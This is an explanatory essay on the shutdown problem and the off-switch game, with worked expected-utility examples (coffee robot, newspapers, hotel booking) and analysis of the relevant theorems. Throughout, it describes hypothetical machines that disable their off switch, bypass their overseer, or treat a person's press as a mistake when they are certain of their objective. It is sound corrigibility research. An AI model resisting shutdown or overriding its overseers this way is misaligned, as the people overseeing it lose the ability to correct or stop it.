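# Whether an AI system's willingness to be shut down depends on how shutdown affects its task

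## The shutdown problem and what the Berkeley study asked

The shutdown problem, a standard problem in AI safety, is how to design a capable, useful machine that pursues a goal, shuts down when people want it to and does not interfere with the switch. This is difficult because a machine can achieve very little once it is off, so almost any goal gives it some reason to stay on. In 2016, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built a small mathematical model of the situation, called the off-switch game. They found that a machine accepts the off switch when it expects the person's decision to serve its goal better than its own judgment would. That can happen if the machine is unsure what the person wants, because a press of the switch is then evidence that its plan was bad. A machine already sure of its goal learns nothing from a press and has a reason to block any press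 it expects to be a mistake.

### Utility, belief and expected utility

The argument uses terms from economics. A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent's beliefs are its estimates of how probable each outcome is, which it revises as evidence comes in. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An ideally rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

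Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee upstairs. Hot coffee has a utility of 10, lukewarm coffee 4, and no coffee 0. The lift delivers hot coffee eight times in ten and gets stuck the other two, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The stairs offer an even chance of hot or lukewarm coffee, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so the robot takes the lift. If it then learns that the lift gets stuck four times in ten, the lift's expected utility falls to 6 and the robot takes the stairs. Its belief has changed, but its utility function hasn't. The Berkeley result also depends on a change of belief, but the machine there is unsure how much the outcome itself is worth.

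In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) offered one reason to describe a machine as an expected-utility maximiser. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by its own standards. Other agents can exploit such inconsistencies, and an agent able to rewrite itself has a reason to remove them. Omohundro argued that, in the limit, it will behave as an expected-utility maximiser. But Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the Berkeley study, told Filan (2021) in an interview for a podcast on AI risk that designing systems to approach full rationality is probably a mistake.

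### Why staying on helps with almost any goal

The paper behind the lecture, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present in an advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract it, and self-protection was one of several he described. His example in the lecture was a chess robot. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so the robot would give a very low score to any action that lets people unplug it. Omohundro later wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew could understand this argument and explain it to his friends, but that very smart adults continued to dispute it.

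In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the study's four authors, replaced the chess example with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Suppose delivered coffee has a utility of 1 and undelivered coffee a utility of 0, and let *p* be the probability that somebody switches the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves its switch alone, its expected utility is 1 − *p*. If it disables the switch first, and loses no utility by doing so, its expected utility is 1. Disabling the switch therefore has the higher expected utility whenever *p* is above zero.

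Under that utility function, the robot has a reason to stay on only because it must be on to deliver the coffee. The function places no value on survival itself, so there is no fear of death for a designer to remove. If a second robot were following behind and certain to deliver the coffee anyway, the first would have no reason to protect its off switch.

Russell made the same point in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, an online exchange with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived, and that nobody competent would leave safeguards out of the objective. Zador objected that a robot that attacks people invites retaliation. To include this in the arithmetic, let *c* be what the robot loses by interfering with the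 switch, so that it interferes only when *c* is smaller than *p*. This rules out many violent schemes but is much less effective against quiet ones, where *c* is small. On safeguards, Russell responded with LeCun's own example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks because they were the wrong objective. He pointed out that a competent company had nonetheless put that objective into a system that reached billions of people.

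The philosopher David Thorstad accepts more of the argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he applies this distinction to shutdown, arguing that a machine's goals may also include respecting people's preferences, which can weigh against staying on.

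The coffee arithmetic still holds, because it concerns a robot with only one goal. But Thorstad is right that whether an incentive lets us predict a machine's behavior depends on what else the machine values, and how strongly. The Berkeley researchers work on this part of the problem by changing what the machine values.

### What a solution has to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out the problem in the form later researchers took up. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite a rational agent's incentives to resist. It must at least tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must preserve people's ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds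 new systems.

The shutdown problem is a small test case for all this. Soares and colleagues take an expected-utility maximiser, add a button that is supposed to stop it, and ask for a utility function that does five things:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press.
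4. It gives the agent an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it has the agent pursue its ordinary goal.

The third demand guards against an agent that values shutdown too highly. If it cannot reach the button, it may do something harmful on purpose so that its programmers will press it. The fifth is needed because a machine that never does anything would meet the other four. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five. They explored utility indifference, which adjusts the agent's goal so that it gains nothing from causing or preventing shutdown.

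They had also considered safeguards of the kind LeCun later recommended, and thought they were unlikely to work. A penalty for deceiving the programmers doesn't remove the agent's reason to deceive them, and it gives the agent a reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster whose design will burn the bread.

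Later authors have shortened the list. In the version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad quotes, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a press because he sees nothing obviously wrong with an agent that encourages people to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

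Soares and colleagues point out that the shutdown problem begins only when an agent is autonomous and intelligent enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the way to the button or talking people out of pressing it. In his lecture slides *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell similarly classes the expense of stopping a system and the difficulty of knowing when to stop it as "ordinary" engineering challenges, and reserves "extraordinary" for an agent that may act to prevent its own shutdown. Whether people have a working switch is a separate question from whether the machine has an incentive to interfere with it. The switch could be a cable to unplug or a legal duty on developers, like the one in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act that Hall describes in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026).

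### The study

Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell released *The Off-Switch Game* in November 2016 and published it in the 2017 proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Hadfield-Menell told Filan that it grew out of the corrigibility paper and Russell's experience of giving talks on AI risk, where people kept bringing up the ability to turn a system off and, in the authors' view, kept missing a fairly plain point about incentives.

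The game has two players, a machine and a person. The machine may act at once, propose its action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell says the machine decides whether the person gets a say because the authors wanted to measure the incentive to bypass oversight, which requires giving the machine an option to act without it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues depart from the earlier work by giving the machine the person's utility as its goal and leaving it uncertain what that utility is. A press of the switch therefore carries information. If a person who has seen the machine's plan switches it off, the plan was probably bad for that person, whereas the machine could conclude nothing about its plan from being knocked out by lightning. The agent in the corrigibility paper cannot make this inference because, as Hadfield-Menell reads that paper, it cannot learn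 anything more about utility, so indifference was the best available option. An agent that can still learn may have a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

These are theorems about an idealised agent. The authors tested no AI system, and they calculated the curves they plot. They compare the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model that represents many messier situations, and say they expect the main insight to generalise, but they do not prove that it does. Five years later, Hadfield-Menell described this whole family of models as primarily an analytical tool, and said that building a current system as the solution to one of them would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk.

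### The task and the goal

The machine in the study has the person's good as its goal, and any task the person assigns is only an imperfect statement of that good. Russell's coffee robot is different because its whole goal is the task of fetching coffee.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) formalize the gap in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava, so her instructions don't mention it, and a robot that takes them literally drives into it. They propose that a robot should treat its stated objective as an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular surroundings in mind. A robot that knows Alice tested it only on grass and dirt can infer that her omission of lava is no evidence that lava is safe, and steer around it.

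When an AI system's task differs from its goal, shutdown can hinder one and serve the other. Suppose the person who asked for coffee sees the robot about to roll over a sleeping cat and switches it off. The task fails because the coffee never comes, but the shutdown serves the goal because the person cares more about the cat. Experiments in which researchers interrupt a language model halfway through a set of problems test what happens when shutdown hinders the task. If the model continues anyway, that alone does not show what its goal is, or whether it has one in the study's sense.

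Giving a machine the person's good as its goal is not enough to make it accept being switched off. LeCun's coffee robot would be finished once it had delivered the coffee, but there is always more good to do for a person. A machine that was certain it knew what was good for the person would therefore always have a reason to stay on, and to override any attempt to switch it off that it judged mistaken. The result also requires the machine to be uncertain about what is good for the person.

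The uncertainty must also be about the right thing. Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent unsure of its utility function could still be incorrigible. In their example, programmers tell a machine to maximise people's internal satisfaction and assume they can voice their displeasure if it misbehaves. The machine is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and tries to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because they object to the definition of the good it started with, and it has no doubt about that definition.

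## How the machine compares acting, waiting and switching itself off

In the off-switch game, the machine is uncertain about a single number, *U*, which is how much the person gains or loses if the machine goes ahead with its plan. The person knows *U*, but the machine has only probabilities for its possible values.

Suppose a household machine is tidying a study and finds a pile of old newspapers, which it plans to throw out. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the owner considers them rubbish and a 20% chance that she is keeping them for a reason. Throwing them out is worth +10 to her in the first case and −30 in the second. The machine can throw them out now, ask her first, or switch itself off.

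### The moves and the payoffs

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, lay out the moves in an order that makes the difference in knowledge explicit:

1. Chance settles the value of *U*. The person observes it and the machine does not.
2. The machine acts at once, waits, or switches itself off.
3. If the machine has waited, the person either allows the action, which the machine then carries out, or presses the switch.

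The payoffs are:

| The machine's choice | If the person would allow the action | If the person would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once yields *U* in both columns because the machine has bypassed the person, so her decision no longer matters. It could do this, for example, by disabling the switch or by throwing the papers out while she is at work.

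Both players receive the same payoff, since the machine's goal is the person's utility. In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell calls games of this kind assistance games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people cannot correctly write down their own utility functions for the machine, but can judge a particular plan when they see it. That seems fair, since few people could list everything in their study that they would mind losing, but the owner would know at once whether the newspapers mattered.

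Setting the value of being off to zero is a convention, because only differences between outcomes affect the machine's choice. *U* is the value of the action minus the value of the machine being off. For example, if a half-tidied study with the machine off is worth −5 to the owner, and a study without newspapers is worth +5, then *U* is 10.

The game consists of a single decision and involves one person. It has no penalty for tampering with the switch, and there is no doubt about what the machine is proposing. The authors left versions without these simplifications for later work.

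### The incentive to wait

Let π be the probability that the person allows the action. It can depend on *U*, because she may be more likely to allow good actions than bad ones. If the machine waits, it gets *U* when she allows the action and 0 when she doesn't, so the expected utility of waiting is E[π*U*], where E stands for the average over everything the machine considers possible. Acting at once is worth E[*U*] and switching off is worth 0. The incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of those two:

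Δ = E[π*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

If Δ is positive, the machine waits. If Δ is negative, the machine acts when E[*U*] is above zero and switches itself off when E[*U*] is below zero. If Δ is zero, waiting ties with the best alternative, and the theory does not determine which one the machine chooses.

Throwing out the newspapers at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2. Switching off is worth 0, so the machine would throw them out if it had nobody to ask. If the owner is perfectly rational, which in this game means she allows the action whenever *U* is zero or more and presses the switch whenever it is negative, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and Δ = 8 − 2 = 6.

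The machine puts an 80% probability on her saying yes, in which case asking doesn't change the outcome. Its whole incentive to ask comes from the 20% chance that she says no and saves it from a loss of 30.

### Why waiting for a perfect person is never worse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general in their Theorem 1. If the person is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the machine thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

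The first part follows from going through the cases one at a time:

- If *U* is positive, the person allows the action. Waiting pays *U*, the same as acting and more than switching off.
- If *U* is negative, she presses the switch. Waiting pays 0, the same as switching off and more than acting.
- If *U* is zero, all three options pay the same.

In every case, waiting does at least as well as acting or switching off, so it does at least as well on average.

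The second part follows from subtracting the averages. Waiting beats acting by the probability that *U* is negative times the average size of the loss, which for the newspapers is 0.2 × 30 = 6. It beats switching off by the probability that *U* is positive times the average gain, or 0.8 × 10 = 8. Δ is the smaller of these two figures. Both are positive when good and bad outcomes are both possible, so Δ is positive too.

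The result requires the machine to be uncertain whether its action is better than being off. A machine that estimates its action is worth somewhere between 1 and 1,000 is very uncertain about *U*, but it is certain that a perfect person would never press the switch, so its Δ is zero.

Changing the machine's confidence in the newspaper example shows how the incentive moves:

| Probability that the owner wants the papers gone | Acting | Waiting | Δ |
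|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Δ is largest at 0.75, where the machine on its own would have no preference between acting and switching off and so gains the most from her decision. At 0.5 it is more uncertain about the papers, but Δ is smaller because without her it would choose the safe option and switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar pattern when they assumed that the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve. A wider curve with the same average produces a larger Δ, and Δ shrinks as the average moves away from zero in either direction if the width stays the same.

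The theorem therefore guarantees that Δ is not negative, but Δ can be very small. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its user. If the assistant assigns equal probability to every value of the booking from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. A small chance of a mistaken press, or a small penalty for asking, would erase that half-unit advantage.

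### Waiting as free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a theorem about the value of information, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. Suppose an agent can choose now, or look at some evidence first without giving anything up. The expected utility of looking first is always at least as high as that of choosing now, and strictly higher if there is any chance that the evidence will change the choice. The usual citation for the theorem is a short 1967 note by I. J. Good, but Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to another neglected forerunner, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

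The proof depends on the order of averaging and choosing. If an agent chooses now, it averages the value of each option over all the cases and then takes the best, which in the newspaper example gives 2, the larger of 2 and 0. If it looks first, it takes the best option in each case and then averages, which gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Looking first cannot give a lower average, because the agent can still make the same choice in every case.

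The agent must be able to observe something without changing it. Skyrms illustrates how this can go wrong with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. The equivalent condition in the off-switch game is that asking the person does not change *U*. Neth notes that this condition can fail, since a machine's proposal might change what the person wants.

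Waiting also differs from gathering information. In Good's theorem the agent sees the evidence and then chooses freely, but in the off-switch game the person's decision is binding, so the machine can't hear her objection and throw the papers out anyway. This matters only when she can make mistakes, because if she never made any, the machine would always agree with her decision once it learned it.

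Neth argues that some agents would rationally refuse free information. An agent may do so if it gives extra weight to the worst case, because evidence can mislead it, or if it isn't certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. Neither objection weakens Theorem 1 much as stated. If the person is perfect and her decision takes effect automatically, waiting is at least as good in every case, so the machine only has to prefer an option that is sometimes better and never worse. It doesn't even have to understand the press of the off switch. In a footnote, Neth similarly ties this kind of refusal to versions of the game in which the machine hears the person's view and then makes the final choice itself.

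### When a press carries no information

Suppose nobody is at the switch, but there is a 20% chance that lightning shuts the machine down while it waits. The machine then shuts down exactly as often as it would with the perfectly rational owner. It completes its plan 80% of the time whatever the newspapers are worth, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Acting at once is still worth 2, so Δ = −0.4.

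The owner and the lightning switch the machine off equally often, but the owner gives it an incentive of 6 to wait, while the lightning gives it an incentive of 0.4 not to wait. The incentives differ because the owner switches it off only when she wants to keep the papers, whereas four-fifths of the lightning strikes happen when she would have been glad to be rid of them.

The same thing happens with any random press. If the probability of being allowed to continue is a fixed *q* that doesn't depend on *U*, then the value of waiting, E[π*U*], is *q* × E[*U*]. That lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[*U*], the value of acting, so it can't be higher than both. It can tie with one of them only if the press never comes, the press always comes, or acting and switching off were equally good to begin with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare these ties to the indifference that Soares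 and colleagues arrived at.

What the machine can learn from a press depends on how the press is connected to *U*. When the perfectly rational owner presses, the machine's probability that she wants to keep the papers rises from 20% to 100%, whereas a lightning strike would leave it at 20%. If the owner set a timer last week to cut the power at five o'clock, the cut would also leave it at 20%, even though a person set it, because the power will go off whether or not the machine is about to throw out something she values.

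### When the machine is already certain

If the machine is certain of *U*, there is nothing left to average, and Δ becomes π*U* − max(*U*, 0). This has two cases:

- If *U* is positive, Δ = −(1 − π)*U*. The machine loses whenever the person stops a good action.
- If *U* is negative, Δ = π*U*. The machine loses whenever she lets a bad action through.

Neither expression can be above zero, and both are zero if the person always allows good actions and always stops bad ones. So when the machine is certain of a nonzero *U*, waiting is among its best options only if the person makes the right decision every time (Corollary 1 in the paper).

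Equation 4, the printed formula for the corollary, has its two cases swapped. It gives −*U*(1 − π) for negative *U* and π*U* for positive *U*, which would mean that a machine that is certain of *U* never loses by waiting, however careless the person is. Exchanging the cases makes the formula agree with the definition of Δ, and the corollary then holds. Wängberg and colleagues also describe Δ as positive when the machine is certain and the person is rational, but in that case it is zero.

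A machine with Δ = 0, unlike one with a positive Δ, has no reason to protect the switch. Suppose it is certain that throwing out the newspapers is worth +10, and the owner presses the switch by mistake one time in a hundred. Waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 10, so it acts. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches matching conclusions with a different set-up, in which the person signals her preferences to the machine and the machine estimates her utility from the signal. The machine never disables its switch if the person is fully rational, but if she is less than fully rational, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

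A designer can produce this kind of certainty by accident. The machine's best estimate for the newspapers is 2. If it has to choose only between acting and switching off, it can ignore the +10 and the −30, treat 2 as a fact, and still make the same choice. But a machine that is certain of 2 would value waiting for the perfect owner at 2 instead of 8, so its Δ would drop from 6 to zero. Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that replacing an uncertain objective with its average is legitimate when the uncertainty can never be resolved, but invalid when more evidence about the objective may arrive. An informed person with an off switch is a source of such evidence.

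A machine might also become certain by learning. Filan suggested to Hadfield-Menell that a machine studying human behaviour would eventually learn all it could from that behaviour, and would then be back in the position of the agent that Soares and colleagues described. Hadfield-Menell replied that this need not happen if people's preferences drift. He added that if the designers had set up the inference correctly and no uncertainty remained, there would arguably be no need for an off switch. That follows from the model, but a machine whose inference was set up incorrectly can be certain and wrong. Even a machine that knows exactly what its owner values may not know some fact about the world that she does.

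*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents in practice usually treat their goals as settled, in which case Corollary 1 would apply to them. It also presents rival views, including Paul Christiano's idea that training which rewards deference could make deference stable.

### Why the machine does not switch itself off

A machine that readily accepts shutdown can still do better by waiting for its owner to decide than by switching itself off when in doubt. In the row of the table where the owner is equally likely to want the papers kept or thrown out, the machine's plan is worth −10 on average, so it would switch itself off if it were alone in the house. With the perfect owner present, it waits, because she will switch it off in the bad half of the cases anyway, and in the good half it gets 10, which it would give up by switching itself off first.

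If the person is perfectly rational, switching off is never better than waiting, and the two are equally good only if the machine is sure that its plan has no chance of doing good. If the machine is sure of that but the person sometimes lets bad plans through, switching off is better than waiting.

The machine also has no reason to provoke the human into pressing the off switch. Soares and colleagues worried about an agent that values shutdown so highly that it misbehaves to get it. The off-switch game gives no reward for being off. A machine that deliberately proposed something terrible would get 0, the same as if it had switched itself off.

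### What it means for shutdown to help the task

Pressing the off switch always has a value of 0 in this model. It helps only when the action it prevents would have been worth less than 0, and the gain equals the loss avoided. For the newspapers, that loss is 30 if the owner wants to keep them. The chance that she does is 0.2, so before the machine knows her preference, her ability to stop it is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6 more than acting without her.

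Every press of the off switch leaves the study untidy, so shutdown benefits the owner but does not help complete the task, as with the coffee robot and the cat. In this model, shutdown helps when continuing the task would give the owner less utility than switching the machine off.

Suppose the machine's goal were the task itself, and it scored 10 for a clear floor and 0 for anything else. It would then be certain that throwing out the papers is worth 10, whatever the owner thinks of them. She would still press one time in five, for the same good reason as before, but each press would now lower the machine's score from 10 to 0. Waiting would be worth 8 and acting 10, so Δ would be −2. Her judgment would be as good as it was when Δ was 6, but the machine's score would not depend on what she is judging, so by that score every press would be a mistake.

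## When the person may press the switch by mistake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. They consider it irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school. Something may be wrong with its driving, but a toddler would struggle to understand the fault, let alone respond to it properly. The problem is the child's reasoning, and the researchers note that their argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

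Adults can be unreliable too. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a self-driving car shouldn't always wait for its driver, because a driver who hasn't been paying attention needs time to start driving again, and until then may do worse than the car's best guess. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) write in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a car should give up control if its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not if a child switches on manual driving by accident.

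If the person can be wrong about when to press the switch, the machine has to compare the harm it might do if she couldn't shut it down with the harm her mistakes might do.

### How much error a machine tolerates

In the newspaper example, there is an 80% chance that throwing the papers out is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −30. Let *e* be the probability that the owner gives the wrong answer, whichever answer is right. Waiting is then worth

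0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 30 × *e* = 8 − 14*e*

Acting at once is still worth 2, so waiting is better as long as *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43. The machine therefore does better by asking its owner even if she is wrong four times in ten.

If the machine is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.2*e* and acting is worth 9.6. The limit on *e* falls to about 0.03, so an owner who is wrong one time in twenty is no longer reliable enough for waiting to be the better choice.

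The limit falls because a confident machine needs stronger evidence to change its decision. Throwing out the papers is better than switching off only if the probability that they are rubbish is above 75%. Suppose the owner is wrong one time in ten. If the machine starts at 80%, a press from her lowers the probability to 31%, so switching off is the better choice. If it starts at 99%, the same press lowers the probability only to 92%. Throwing the papers out still has the higher expected value, so the machine would treat the press as a probable mistake. At the limits of 0.43 and 0.03, a press lowers the probability to exactly 75%.

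| Probability that the owner wants the papers gone | Error rate below which waiting is best | What the machine does above that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Switches itself off |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | Either of the other two |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | Acts at once |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | Acts at once |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | Acts at once |
| 1 | 0 | Acts at once |

The more confident a machine is that its plan is good, or that it is bad, the less error it will therefore tolerate from its owner. When the plan has a 0.5 probability of being good, it is worth −10 on average. If the owner is wrong more than a quarter of the time, the machine does better to switch itself off than to leave the decision to the owner, who would allow too much damage.

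The limit also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the machine is 99% sure but the papers include something irreplaceable, so that throwing them out by mistake would mean a loss of 300 instead of 30, the limit rises from 0.03 to 0.23. A machine that is almost sure it is right can therefore still have good reason to ask a fairly unreliable person, provided it accounts for how bad the unlikely outcome would be.

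### Stopping good plans and letting bad ones through

The owner can make two mistakes, and they affect the machine differently. Let *s* be the probability that she stops a good plan and *t* the probability that she lets a bad one through. In the 80% case, waiting is worth 8 − 8*s* − 6*t*, and it beats acting when 8*s* + 6*t* is less than 6.

A machine that would otherwise act has a reason to bypass the person only if she sometimes stops a good plan. If she never does, the worst she can do is approve everything, in which case waiting and acting are both worth 2. If she catches every bad plan, she can stop up to three-quarters of the good ones before the machine would do better without her. For the machine that is 99% sure, that limit is only 3%.

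Wängberg and colleagues generalized this calculation. They thought Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assumptions about the machine's beliefs and the person's errors were often unnatural, and they wanted a method that would work for any others. They call a person *p*-rational if she chooses the better of two options with probability *p*. When she makes a mistake, she chooses the worse option, just as a perfectly rational person with the opposite preferences would. They could therefore replace the fallible person with a perfectly rational one whose utility function is random. It is her real utility function with probability *p*, and its negative otherwise.

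The plan may be good or bad, and the person may be rational or "anti-rational", which gives four possible situations. When she is anti-rational, she and the machine are opponents, and whatever one gains the other loses. Wängberg and colleagues defend this description by arguing that a machine whose purpose is to maximise her payoff will still not want her to decide if it believes she is too irrational to judge what is good for her.

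They found that the machine's choice depends on five numbers:

- the probability that the plan is good
- the average gain if it is good
- the average loss if it is bad
- the probability that the person decides correctly about a good plan
- the probability that she decides correctly about a bad plan

In the newspaper example, these are 0.8, 10, 30, 1 − *s* and 1 − *t*. Nothing else about the machine's beliefs affects its choice. If it thought a successful clear-out was equally likely to be worth 5 or 15, it would make the same choice as if it were sure of 10.

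Wängberg and colleagues claim too much when they present this as a complete account for any beliefs and any pattern of error. Their formula multiplies the average gain by the average rate of correct decisions, which is exact only if the person is as likely to be wrong about a large gain as about a small one. Suppose a good plan is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and the owner wrongly stops it 40% of the time when it is worth 1 and never when it is worth 19. She is right 80% of the time and the average gain is 10, so the formula gives waiting a value of 8. The correct value is (0.6 × 1 + 19) / 2 = 9.8. If people take more care over important decisions, a calculation from the five numbers understates how useful they are.

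*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* raises a different objection, that it is counterintuitive to model an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. This is a fair objection to the description, since a toddler who hits a button isn't trying to harm herself. But it doesn't change the calculation, because the machine's choice depends only on how often the person makes mistakes and how much harm they do.

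### A person who errs more when less is at stake

The noisily rational person in the original study does take more care over important decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the probability that she allows a plan worth *U* in their Equation 5:

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

Here exp is the exponential function and β measures how error-prone she is, in the same units as utility. If *U* is zero, she is equally likely to allow the plan or stop it. The probability that she allows it approaches 1 as *U* rises and 0 as *U* falls. She is almost perfectly rational when β is close to zero, and presses almost at random when β is very large.

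If the owner of the newspapers has a β of 10, she lets the machine throw out rubbish 73% of the time and papers she wants only 5% of the time, which makes waiting worth about 5.6. She is wrong in about 22% of cases overall. If she were wrong 22% of the time regardless of the stakes, waiting would be worth only about 4.9. The noisily rational owner is more useful because she makes fewer serious mistakes.

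Researchers often use this formula, under the name Boltzmann rationality, to infer what people want from what they do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several justifications for it, including a model in which people have to spend energy to find out which option is best. It also argues that richer models are necessary and notes other plausible ways to describe noisy choice. In one, a person perceives the value of each option with some random error and picks the one that looks best.

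A more serious problem is that people's errors are often systematic. Equation 5 treats gains and losses symmetrically, so a person is as likely to stop a plan worth +10 as to allow one worth −10. That doesn't describe a nervous owner who stops anything unfamiliar, or a busy one who approves everything without reading it. Even if the two are wrong equally often, only the nervous owner gives a confident machine a reason to bypass her. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes a model that allows for systematic errors, and in its experiments the model predicted human behaviour better than Boltzmann rationality did.

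### How uncertainty and error trade off

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the machine's uncertainty and the person's error in a single formula, their Theorem 2. They assume that the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, which measures the curve's width. The incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

The second term, |μ| Pr(C), is what the machine would lose by waiting if the person's decisions had nothing to do with *U*. C is the event that she overrides the machine's best guess, which the paper calls a correction, although she may be wrong. If μ is positive, the machine would have acted without her, so she overrides it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, it would have switched itself off, so she overrides it by letting the plan go ahead. If overrides were random, like the lightning strikes in the earlier example, the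 machine would lose |μ| on average from each one.

The first term, σ² E[π′], is what the machine gains because her decisions depend on *U*. Here π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly the probability that she allows the plan rises as the plan gets better, and E[π′] is the average of that slope over the machine's beliefs. The average is high if she distinguishes well between plans in the range the machine considers likely. It is multiplied by σ² because good plans are much better than bad ones when that range is wide.

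The proof uses the fact that, when *U* follows a bell curve, the average of *U* times any well-behaved function equals μ times the function's average plus σ² times its average slope. Applying this to π splits the value of waiting into μE[π] and σ² E[π′]. The first term is what waiting would be worth if the person decided at random but allowed the action equally often. Subtracting the larger of μ (the value of acting) and 0 (the value of switching off) turns this term into −|μ| Pr(C).

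For a perfectly rational person, π jumps from 0 to 1 when *U* reaches zero and is flat everywhere else, so E[π′] is the height of the machine's bell curve at zero. If μ = 1 and σ = 1, that height is 0.242 and the probability of a press is 0.159, so Δ is about 0.08. If μ stays at 1 and σ = 2, the height falls to 0.176, but σ² is 4, so the first term rises to 0.704. The probability of a press rises to 0.309, and Δ rises to about 0.40.

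The table compares her with a noisily rational person whose β is 1, with μ = 1 throughout and the figures rounded.

| Person | σ | σ² E[π′] | \|μ\| Pr(C) | Δ | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.083 | Waits |
| Perfectly rational | 2 | 0.704 | 0.309 | 0.396 | Waits |
| Noisily rational | 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 | Acts at once |
| Noisily rational | 2 | 0.562 | 0.352 | 0.210 | Waits |

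The noisily rational person decides the same way in both of her rows. The machine bypasses her when σ is 1 and waits for her when σ is 2, although it expects its plan to be worth the same in both cases. The toddler in the car is a more extreme version of the row where the machine acts at once, with a smaller σ and a larger β.

Part of the effect comes from the stakes. A wider curve makes the machine less sure whether its plan is good, but it also makes very good and very bad plans more likely, and a noisily rational person usually judges those correctly. A person with a fixed error rate doesn't become more accurate as the curve widens, but uncertainty still makes the machine more willing to wait for her. With μ = 1, it will wait if she is wrong less than about 7% of the time when σ is 1, and less than about 22% when σ is 2.

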